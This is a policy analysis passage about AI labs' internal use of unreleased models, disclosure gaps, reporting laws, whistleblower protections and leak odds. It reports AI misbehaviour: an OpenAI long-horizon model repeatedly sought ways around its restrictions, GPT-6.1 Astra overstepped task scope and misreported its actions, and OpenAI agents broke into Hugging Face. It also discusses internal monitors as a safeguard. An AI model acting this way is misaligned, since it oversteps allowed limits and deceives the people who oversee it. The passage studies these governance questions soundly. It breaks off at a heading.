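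### Why a lab would keep its best system

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, predicted early on that companies would be the first to use the most advanced systems they built. It based this on the labs' incentives. AI researchers are the labs' scarcest and most valuable workers. A company with a system that can do part of their work improves its next system faster, uses that one to improve the one after it, and so pulls further ahead of its rivals. Selling access to the system earns money but may also help competitors. Stix and colleagues therefore expected companies to sell less of their best technology as competition increased, and thought that some systems might never be used outside the companies that built them.

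They also argued that an internal system can differ from the public version in ways that matter for safety. It may have fewer safeguards and more permissions, staff may have privileged access to it, and the company may use it in the research that produces its successors. They thought it plausible that companies used such systems with minimal scrutiny, but found no public evidence for or against this. Their two main fears were that an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals would corrupt the research on its successors, and that a company would gain economic and political power without anyone noticing. The second fear is close to the problem of an *undetected breach*, since a government that quietly relied on such a company could also gain power unnoticed.

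Stix and colleagues wrote that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent", a judgment mainly about practice. But when they reviewed more than twenty passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, they found that "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release in most of them, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use.

A year and a half later, their prediction about where the best systems would be used looks right. Their explanation has less support so far, because the labs say they held models back for safety reasons. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed the scope of its tasks and didn't always accurately report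 what it had done. Still, a company that held a model back to gain an advantage could give the same reason, and outsiders couldn't easily tell the difference. Mills reports that people at both companies and other researchers are debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. The companies could still sell science or enterprise products that draw on those models.

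The labs have also started to govern internal use themselves. Anthropic's 24-hour review is one example, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more thorough one. OpenAI had given some staff a model that could work on its own for very long periods, but withdrew it after it repeatedly looked for ways around its restrictions. The company then built new tests from those failures and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something no one would approve. It restored limited access after replaying some of the earlier cases against the new safeguards. No law required any of this, and outsiders cannot check how well the monitor works.

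Stix and colleagues proposed what they call targeted transparency, in which companies would share a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant government agencies before internal use began. Even if every lab adopted it, the proposal would give Washington more information about its own companies but leave foreign governments such as China's knowing about as little as they do today.

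### What the labs have disclosed, and when

The public has often first learned of OpenAI's unreleased models through their mathematical results. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that another internal model, the long-horizon model it later had to withdraw, had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from GPT-6 Astra, a month before that model's release. Five days after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result and attributed it to an internal model "significantly more capable" than Astra.

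According to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a "research" version of Claude that the company hasn't released. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) had already mentioned such a version on 8 September.

The table below gives the dates that outsiders can establish for these models. The latest possible start date for the long-horizon model is based on Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, which calculated that OpenAI disclosed one incident involving the model at least ten weeks after it happened.

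| Model | Use before or without release | Public account by the lab or press | Time between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff from 24 February 2026; selected partners from April | 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Staff by about 11 May 2026 at the latest; access later paused, then restored | 20 May 2026 for the mathematics; 20 July for the misbehaviour | At least 9 days; at least 10 weeks | OpenAI, Transformer |
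| Model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts | Agents at work from 1 September 2026, during training | 8 September 2026; manuscripts on 6 October | 7 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, start date not public | 28 September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the October release | Cannot be established | Rai |
| Research version of Claude | Staff, start date not public | By 8 September 2026 | Cannot be established | Axios |

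These intervals are short compared with the lead of a year or more over China that Trump claims for the United States. But they cover only models that the labs disclosed or reporters heard about. A model that stayed secret would not be in the table, so the table can't show the longest a lab could keep one hidden. The most spectacular result has the shortest interval because OpenAI had strong reasons to publish a solution to a problem with a million-dollar prize. A company that found a faster way to train models would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

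A lab's first announcement of a model may also leave out what a foreign government would most want to know. On 20 May, OpenAI publicized the long-horizon model's mathematical work without mentioning that the model had misbehaved. For the next two months, outsiders knew that the model existed and was good at geometry, but not that OpenAI had withdrawn it from its own staff.

Anthropic alone decides whether an unreleased model is risky enough to include in its public safety reports. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, the company publishes Risk Reports that cover every public model, and internal models when Anthropic determines that they pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February, the same day that staff got access to Mythos Preview. The Risk Report current at the time discussed nothing more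 capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Six weeks later, Mythos Preview's system card put the overall risk from misaligned behaviour at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic may have reasonably concluded in February that the extra risk wasn't significant, but readers of the February report had no way of knowing that the company had a more capable model to assess.

OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work offers some evidence that news of unpublished results spreads quickly between labs. On 1 September, the company heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous mathematics problems, and this was part of the reason it started its own attempt. It later traced the rumour to the work of an Anthropic employee and a professor at New York University. After finishing its proof, OpenAI contacted them to propose a joint announcement and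 learned that they had solved a different but related problem. A foreign intelligence service that relied on the same inaccurate gossip would learn that something had happened but could easily be wrong about what it was.

Published results give Beijing some solid information. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, some with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. If a proof passes the check, some system or person at OpenAI could produce it, even if Beijing distrusts the company. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing power used, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro time per result.

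How the model reached its results is much harder to check. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who considers such claims unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's name. A Chinese analyst could therefore infer the model's minimum ability in mathematics, but not how much it costs to run, how it performs on weapons-related work, or whether OpenAI has a better one.

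Cancelling a release doesn't necessarily end a model's use. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI would keep the base model for future generations of GPT-6 and retrain it, rewarding the right behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for releasing models to users. Her statement doesn't rule out a lower bar for internal use.

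### AI in the labs' own research

Research on the next model is probably the use of an unreleased model that matters most for the balance between the two countries. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than one percent in February, with people still supervising. It has also said that about 30,000 agents are involved in its research. In June it said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems.

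OpenAI uses a different measure. It announced on 6 September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Transformer reported in July that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing code internally a hundredfold in six months, and that the planned intern would use around eight times as much effective computing power as the Chinese lab DeepSeek had in total.

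You can't compare these claims across labs. One is a share of research work, another is a share of code, and another is a company's announcement that it had met a definition. Each lab chose its own measure and graded itself, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A lab might want a high number if it is preparing to sell shares, or a low one if it is worried about regulation. Outsiders don't have the records to correct for any such bias.

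The Mythos Preview system card shows how much of this depends on judgment, even when a company is trying to be careful. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of research progress into one. The company found that the model had improved faster than the previous trend predicted, but it attributed the extra gains to factors other than AI doing the research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model, partly because the model had reached the top of many of its objective tests. That left the company with noisy trends and the impressions of its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

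If a pledge capped how much research AI may do without people, the parties would need an agreed way of counting it. At present, an American company could honestly report being over or under any plausible cap, depending on how it defined research that AI "leads".

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to cover AI companies' internal use of their models. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to consider whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

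The public doesn't see these summaries. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer that outsiders have "no way to know" what companies file. According to Transformer, an earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but companies fought that requirement and legislators dropped it. In the documents they do publish, companies may omit material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. One AI science adviser at the state office reviews the summaries, and the state can't order a company to change its plans based on them.

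Transformer slightly overstates the case when it concludes that developers can write basically whatever they want, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can easily avoid lying by writing little. The law's focus on catastrophic risk, defined in terms of disasters that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, is also a poor fit for most pledges to China. A lab that trained a model far beyond an agreed limit, and honestly judged it safe, would have no duty in California to report how capable the model was.

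New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text on internal use is nearly identical to California's, and it too lets companies redact sensitive material. But New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations, which might specify what a report on internal use must contain. If they did, New York officials would know much more about internal use than California's, although the reports would still not be public.

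Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in mid-2026. From January 2028, developers will need a third-party audit of whether they are following their own safety plans, though the auditor won't judge the quality of those plans. This could still be the most useful provision in the three laws for a promise between governments, because it gets companies used to letting an independent person compare their internal records with a written commitment. If a company wrote the limit from a pledge into its plan, the auditor would have to check whether the company was following it. But no state can make a company add that limit for the sake of a federal promise to China, and a company could rewrite its plan.

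All three states set a high bar for reporting accidents. Mackenzie Arnold, a legal commentator quoted in Transformer, thought the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would seemingly not have qualified in any of them. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, also in July. It would let the federal government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

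### Reporting to Brussels

European officials may learn some things about American models that Americans don't. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories with the most capable models send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time it goes on the European market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, so it covers some internal use. Companies publish at most a summary, from which they may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

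But the report is tied to a product reaching the European market, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before then. Its preamble also suggests that a company using its own model for purely internal processes has not placed it on the market, so long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Whether this exempts a model that a lab never sells but uses to build the ones it does is open to argument. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* lists a memorandum by the organization that sets out arguments that internal deployment falls within the Act, along with possible exceptions and objections. If regulators accepted the arguments, the AI Office could ask about models used only inside American labs. Its officials have to protect confidential information, so Beijing would gain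 little directly, but a European government that knew of a violation might raise it with Washington.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the labs

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and other outlets, the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. These controls could cover a company's internal use of its models, since they concern how it runs itself. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company's auditor and board committee normally report to its directors rather than to the public, and they see whatever the company's contracts allow. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. That person would answer to the same president who had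 made the pledge, which is a weakness from Beijing's point of view.

Independent evaluators working inside the labs could observe a model while the company trains it and notice when staff start to use it. This comes closer to verification than anything else on the American side, because it doesn't depend on what the company chooses to report afterwards. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and proposed placing such evaluators in the labs as the first step. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

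Outside testing does not yet verify a pledge, though. The companies agreed to it voluntarily and can change its terms. The evaluators test for safety, and a safe model can still exceed an agreed limit on capability. Foreign governments would most need to know whether evaluators may publish findings that the company dislikes. The UK institute's experience with GPT-5.5 is a warning, since its testers found a serious problem and OpenAI still made the final decision to release the model. A Chinese official would also want to know who chose the evaluators. If they were all American, or all paid by the labs, their findings would do little to reassure Beijing.

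### Classified testing

Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process, led by national security agencies, to measure how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Asia Society, the agencies will use a secret benchmark to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages developers of those models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Taking part is voluntary, but some in the industry fear that the process will in practice become a licensing system.

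The order covers internal use poorly. Its 30-day period comes before a model's release, and a model that a lab intends to keep for itself has no release date. The agencies could still ask to see such a model, and a company with large government contracts might find it hard to refuse. Because the order focuses on cyberattacks, the government may also learn much more about a model's hacking skills than about its role in research.

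The results go to officials with security clearances rather than into a redacted public report. Some of this testing began before the order. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American nuclear weapons program, has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment for knowledge that would help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Outsiders know that the tests take place and that the partners have developed filters to block dangerous requests. The secrecy is sensible, since a published list of what a model got right would help a weapons builder.

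Public testing has become less reliable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the government's deepest expertise in evaluating models and used to publish its evaluations. In June, administration officials reportedly told it to pause publication while they carried out the order. The White House pushed out one director in April after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and his successor resigned in July after three months. The center's agreements with the leading labs are voluntary, and it can't stop a release.

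Classified testing, like closed briefings to Congress, may well make an American breach less likely, because a president who wanted to keep a pledge would know more about what the companies were doing. But it gives Beijing nothing to rely on.

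## The legal duties that keep insiders silent

Official reports on secret AI work go mostly to people with clearances, so the claim that Beijing would learn of an American breach depends heavily on insiders deciding to talk. Suppose Washington has pledged not to train models beyond an agreed limit, and an engineer at a lab discovers that her company has exceeded it with the government's knowledge. Meanwhile, a civilian official at the Pentagon finds that a program on a classified network has begun launching strikes without human involvement, contrary to the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it. If they speak out, the engineer risks her savings and career, and the official risks prison. American law gives each of them some safe ways to report wrongdoing, but it mostly defines wrongdoing as a violation of law or a danger to the public, and a broken pledge may be neither.

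### What the engineer signed

Labs normally require new staff to sign a *nondisclosure agreement* (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they learn at work. It typically covers information such as an unreleased model's test scores and the size of its training run, and it still applies after they leave. The company can sue a former employee who breaks it.

Trade secret law adds criminal penalties. It protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Stealing or passing on a trade secret can bring up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the person knows that it will benefit a foreign government. An engineer who wrote to the Chinese embassy would risk the heavier charge even if her motives were good. A bare statement that her company had passed an agreed limit might not count as a trade secret, but the details she would need to be believed probably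 would.

An exception Congress created in 2016 lets a person give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The exception doesn't cover telling a journalist, and it doesn't mention political commitments.

For many engineers, the stronger pressure is financial. A large part of their pay is equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years, and engineers who are fired normally lose whatever has not yet vested. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, that it is uncertain whether a whistleblower could recover this equity in court. They add that foreign staff may depend on their employer for a visa.

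### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. It contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism whether or not the criticism reveals a secret. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), Piper wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", and that even acknowledging the NDA existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

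People who had signed could not safely describe the terms, so it mattered that some former employees had not signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, said publicly that he had refused to sign and had expected to lose most of his family's wealth. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a compilation on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that another former employee, Cullen O'Keefe, said he was under no non-disparagement obligation.

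OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied within days. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that its exit papers should never have contained the provision, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. In two of the cases she reviewed, the departing employee had seven days to sign.

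On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". It released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were those whose agreements also barred the company from criticising them.

Less than a week after the first report, OpenAI gave up the terms that let it punish former employees for criticism, which is good evidence for American openness. But former employees still had to keep the company's confidential information secret, and that would include an engineer's knowledge of a hidden training run.

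Later policies follow the same division. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In that month's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. California's SB 53 has also restricted labs' contracts since January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not make or enforce any contract or policy that prevents certain employees from taking listed concerns to listed recipients, who do not include reporters or foreign governments. The developer must also remind those employees of their rights.

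### What staff say in public

Some lab employees do speak out. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had come second to products. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. The Google staff's request to refuse classified work and the anonymous warnings about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026.

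Most public warnings from insiders are opinions about risk, which reveal no protected information. The 2024 letter, however, asked companies not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed, which suggests that staff did not already have that freedom. It also accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets. Beijing would learn from public warnings that insiders are worried, and perhaps that a lab has something far more powerful than its products, but not that the lab had crossed a particular limit on a particular date.

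### What the official signed

Before he saw anything secret, the Pentagon official signed a stricter agreement, the government's standard form for people with clearances. It bars him for life from giving classified information to anyone the government has not authorised to receive it. An engineer whom a lab sends to work on a classified network has to sign it too, on top of her NDA.

People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit their writing on related subjects to the government before publishing it. This *prepublication review* applies even to writing that contains nothing secret. Frank Snepp, a former officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from the book, even though the government hadn't claimed in court that it contained classified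 information.

Criminal law doesn't depend on these promises. The Espionage Act of 1917 covers information "relating to the national defense" that a person has reason to believe could harm the United States or be used "to the advantage of any foreign nation". Proof that the United States was breaking a pledge to China would nearly always be to China's advantage. An official who gave it to a newspaper could face up to ten years in prison on each count, and judges have generally refused to let defendants argue that the public benefited. Giving it directly to China, which most needs to know about a breach, falls under a separate section with heavier penalties, up to life imprisonment and, in some cases, death.

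Barack Obama's 2009 order on classified information barred officials from classifying anything to "conceal violations of law" or prevent embarrassment. But an insider who publishes a secret because he thinks it was improperly classified still risks prosecution. The government may also revoke his clearance, without which he can't do his job. Rules dating from 2012 forbid agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but an insider who alleges retaliation would have to make his case mostly inside the executive branch.

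If he sued over his treatment, the government could invoke the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. Sometimes a judge dismisses the case because it can't proceed without that evidence. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, in a suit by the widows of three civilians who died when a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed. The government refused to produce the accident report. The report, declassified decades later, contained evidence of poor maintenance and little about the equipment. Judges who accept such a claim without reading the document, as the Court did then, can't tell whether the government is protecting a military secret or avoiding embarrassment.

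### Secrecy orders on private inventors

The government can also silence people who have neither a clearance nor a government contract. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, patent examiners send applications that may affect national security to the military and other agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the patent office must withhold the patent and issue a secrecy order. The inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention must then keep it secret or face a fine and up to two years in prison.

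Nestor's law-review note *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) explains why inventors struggle to predict or challenge a secrecy order. The government's current list of sensitive subjects is secret, and the last readable version, from 1971, includes inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons. Orders last a year in peacetime, but the government can keep renewing them. Inventors can appeal within the government, often without knowing why it chose their invention. Nestor argues that the orders may violate the First Amendment, but that inventors struggle to get a court to hear the argument. The Federation of American Scientists (2016), a policy group that tracks the orders, described one such challenge, which failed because the inventors lacked standing to sue. They settled a separate compensation claim for $63,000.

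The patent office reported 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. It issued 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, but none on private inventors. The newest count is 6,543 orders in force, from the video *Your patent sucks* by Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, who also reports 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

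The total is large, but most of the orders cover inventions the government made or paid for, and their inventors often had secrecy duties already. The Act also takes effect only when someone applies for a patent. A lab that wanted to hide a better training method would not apply, since a patent has to explain how the invention works. Secrecy orders could therefore hide some military hardware relevant to a pledge, such as a new sensor or guidance system, but they probably matter little for unreleased models.

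### Where insiders may safely report

The law forbids retaliation against someone who makes a *protected disclosure*, which is a report of wrongdoing about a listed matter to a listed recipient. The engineer and the official have different lists, and one of the engineer's lists is in a bill that has not become law.

| Route | Who may use it | What they may report | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
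| California's general whistleblower law | Employees of any company, but not contractors | A "violation of state or federal statute", or of a rule or regulation | Government agencies, law enforcement, managers |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53's rules on frontier AI | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers |
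| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | A violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a danger the company hasn't properly addressed | Congress, the US attorney general, regulators, managers |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants outside the intelligence agencies | A violation of "any law, rule, or regulation", an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or waste, or a danger to public health or safety | Anyone, if the information isn't secret; otherwise inspectors general and, in some cases, Congress |
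| Intelligence whistleblower channel | Intelligence employees and contractors | An "urgent concern" about an intelligence activity | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees |

California's general whistleblower law protects people only when they report something illegal. SB 53 improved on it by also protecting some employees who report a danger. This matters because new AI risks often break no law, as the think tank LawAI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. But few people clearly have this right. SB 53 gives it to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and LawAI thinks courts could read this to include anyone working on information security or only a few people on a safety team. Contractors, who do much of the safety testing, have no protection. Early drafts covered them, according to San Francisco Public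 Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

A California official can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a firm with more than $500 million in revenue. The engineer's lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent, because once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

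The federal bill would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and it went to the committee on health, education and labour (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Grassley has complained that restrictive NDAs and severance terms deter people from reporting to the government. His office announced that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

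Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want several gaps closed. It wouldn't cover outside evaluators whose employers test a lab's models, although they are among the people best placed to notice a violation. It also wouldn't protect someone who went to the public after every other channel had failed. And a whistleblower reporting a danger would have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues find this requirement nowhere else in federal whistleblower law, and it would let a company defend itself by pointing to almost any response.

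The two civil-service routes work better in some ways than any open to the engineer. A Pentagon official may lawfully take unclassified evidence of lawbreaking to a newspaper, which a Chinese official could not safely do. The Pentagon official may also give classified evidence to an inspector general. Intelligence staff can get a complaint to Congress. The inspector general has fourteen days to decide whether it is credible, and the head of the agency or the director of national intelligence then has seven days to pass it on. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may approach the congressional committees directly after following security instructions.

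This channel has failed at least temporarily, though. In August 2019 a CIA officer filed a complaint about Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine's president, which the inspector general found credible and urgent. The Justice Department concluded that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, because a president's phone call wasn't an intelligence activity, and the acting director of national intelligence held it back. The complaint reached the committees about six weeks after the officer filed it, once the dispute had become public. The case showed that an administration can delay a complaint if its lawyers decide that it falls outside the legal definition.

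### Does breaking a pledge count?

The Shenzhen understanding is neither a statute nor a regulation, so if the engineer or the official reported only that the United States had broken it, most of the wording in these laws would not cover the report. For civil servants, the Whistleblower Protection Act also excludes complaints about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority", unless they reveal one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. A president's decision to ignore his own political promise seems to be such a policy decision. The intelligence channel likewise excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters".

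A broken promise would not clearly count as "abuse of authority" on its own. The board that hears civil servants' appeals has long defined the term as an arbitrary use of power that harms someone's rights or benefits the official or his favourites. A secret strike program doesn't benefit the officials running it or their friends, so an insider would have to argue that it violated the rights of the people it targeted, which would be a bold claim for someone risking his career.

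The best reply is that a breach may also violate domestic law. The official's strike program would probably involve an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon's own directive requires senior officials to approve. He could report a violation of the directive if nobody had approved the program, or a violation of a statute if the deputy secretary had waived the review without telling Congress in time. But if the right people had approved it and notified the committees, the program would break the pledge without breaking the law, and he would have nothing clearly reportable. Even on nuclear weapons, Congress adopted a principle close to the 2024 pledge only as a statement of policy, which leaves room to argue about whether anyone violated it.

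A breach might also create a danger that the law covers. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control, if a single incident could reach the law's threshold of harm. An engineer could report the hidden model if she had good reason to expect such an incident, but not if it was merely more capable than the pledge allowed. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the law puts a heavy moral responsibility on employees to say what the risks are, and a pledge would not make that judgment easier.

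SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). Because the pledge isn't law, a government program that breaks it can still be lawful. A lab could then argue that the exclusion covers its work for that program, although a court might hold that the exclusion protects only the government's activity.

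The federal bill would let staff report dangers to national security as well as public safety. An engineer could reasonably argue that cheating a nuclear-armed rival is dangerous because the rival may find out and retaliate. But the government she would be reporting to would have chosen that risk, perhaps on the advice of people who thought keeping the pledge was more dangerous.

Insiders can report a lie about a breach more easily than the breach itself. LawAI reads SB 53 as letting any employee report a violation of its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer would therefore have a much stronger case if a lab secretly ignored a limit in its published safety plan while claiming to follow it. Intelligence staff can report an "urgent concern", which includes making a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity or willfully withholding important facts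 about one. They would not have these grounds if the administration briefed the committees honestly in a closed session.

The Frontier Act could also affect what the engineer may report. According to the office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, it would replace state frontier-safety laws, including California's, with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, September 2026). If it passed, a company that broke the new rules would be violating federal law, so Grassley's bill would become more useful to the engineer.

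Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by writing a pledge into a statute, since an insider who reported a breach would then be reporting a violation of law. The report would still go to an inspector general, a regulator or a committee in Washington. If the evidence was classified, those officials too would have to keep it from Beijing.

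## How often secrets come out, and how late

Some insiders talk even though they could lose their equity or go to prison. Whether Beijing could count on such a leak depends on how many people know the secret, how likely each is to reveal it, and how long officials need to keep it.

### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put these three quantities into one formula. David Robert Grimes, a physicist then at the University of Oxford, wanted to show that nobody could have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer, because too many people would have had to keep quiet. If *N* people know a secret, and each has the same chance *p* of revealing it in any year, the chance that it comes out within *t* years is

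L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep the secret for a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one talks, on purpose or by accident. Grimes treats this chance as a constant yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential converts it into the chance of exposure over several years.

Grimes could not measure p directly, so he estimated it from three secrets that had come out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. For PRISM, the internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, he used the entire staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), 30,000 people, and six years of secrecy, which gives a p of about 4 in a million per year. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, gives nearly the same number,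 from 6,700 people and 25 years. Misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory, with 500 people and six years, gives about 245 in a million, some sixty times as high. Grimes used the lowest value, the one most favorable to keeping a secret.

Five weeks later, Grimes (2016) published *Correction*, explaining that his original equations were wrong when the number of people who know the secret changes over time. The formula for a group of constant size is still correct.

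With p at 4.09 in a million, a program that 5,000 people know about has about a 2 percent chance of being revealed by one of them in a given year, and about a 10 percent chance over five years. The five-year chance is about 1 percent with 500 people and about 44 percent with 30,000. The table also gives the chances for Grimes's highest value of p and for a period of eighteen months, the upper end of Trump's estimate of the American lead over China.

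| People who know | 18 months, low p | 5 years, low p | 18 months, high p | 5 years, high p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.3% | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 3% | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 16% | 44% | 78% | 99% |

For a limit on AI capability, the eighteen-month columns matter most. A few hundred people is a plausible number for those who would know that one lab had passed the limit. For a group of 500, the formula gives a chance of exposure somewhere between almost nothing and one in six. (It can't give more than 78 percent for eighteen months, however many people know, because the yearly rate in it never exceeds 1. It probably understates the risk for very large or very careless groups.)

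### What the estimate rests on

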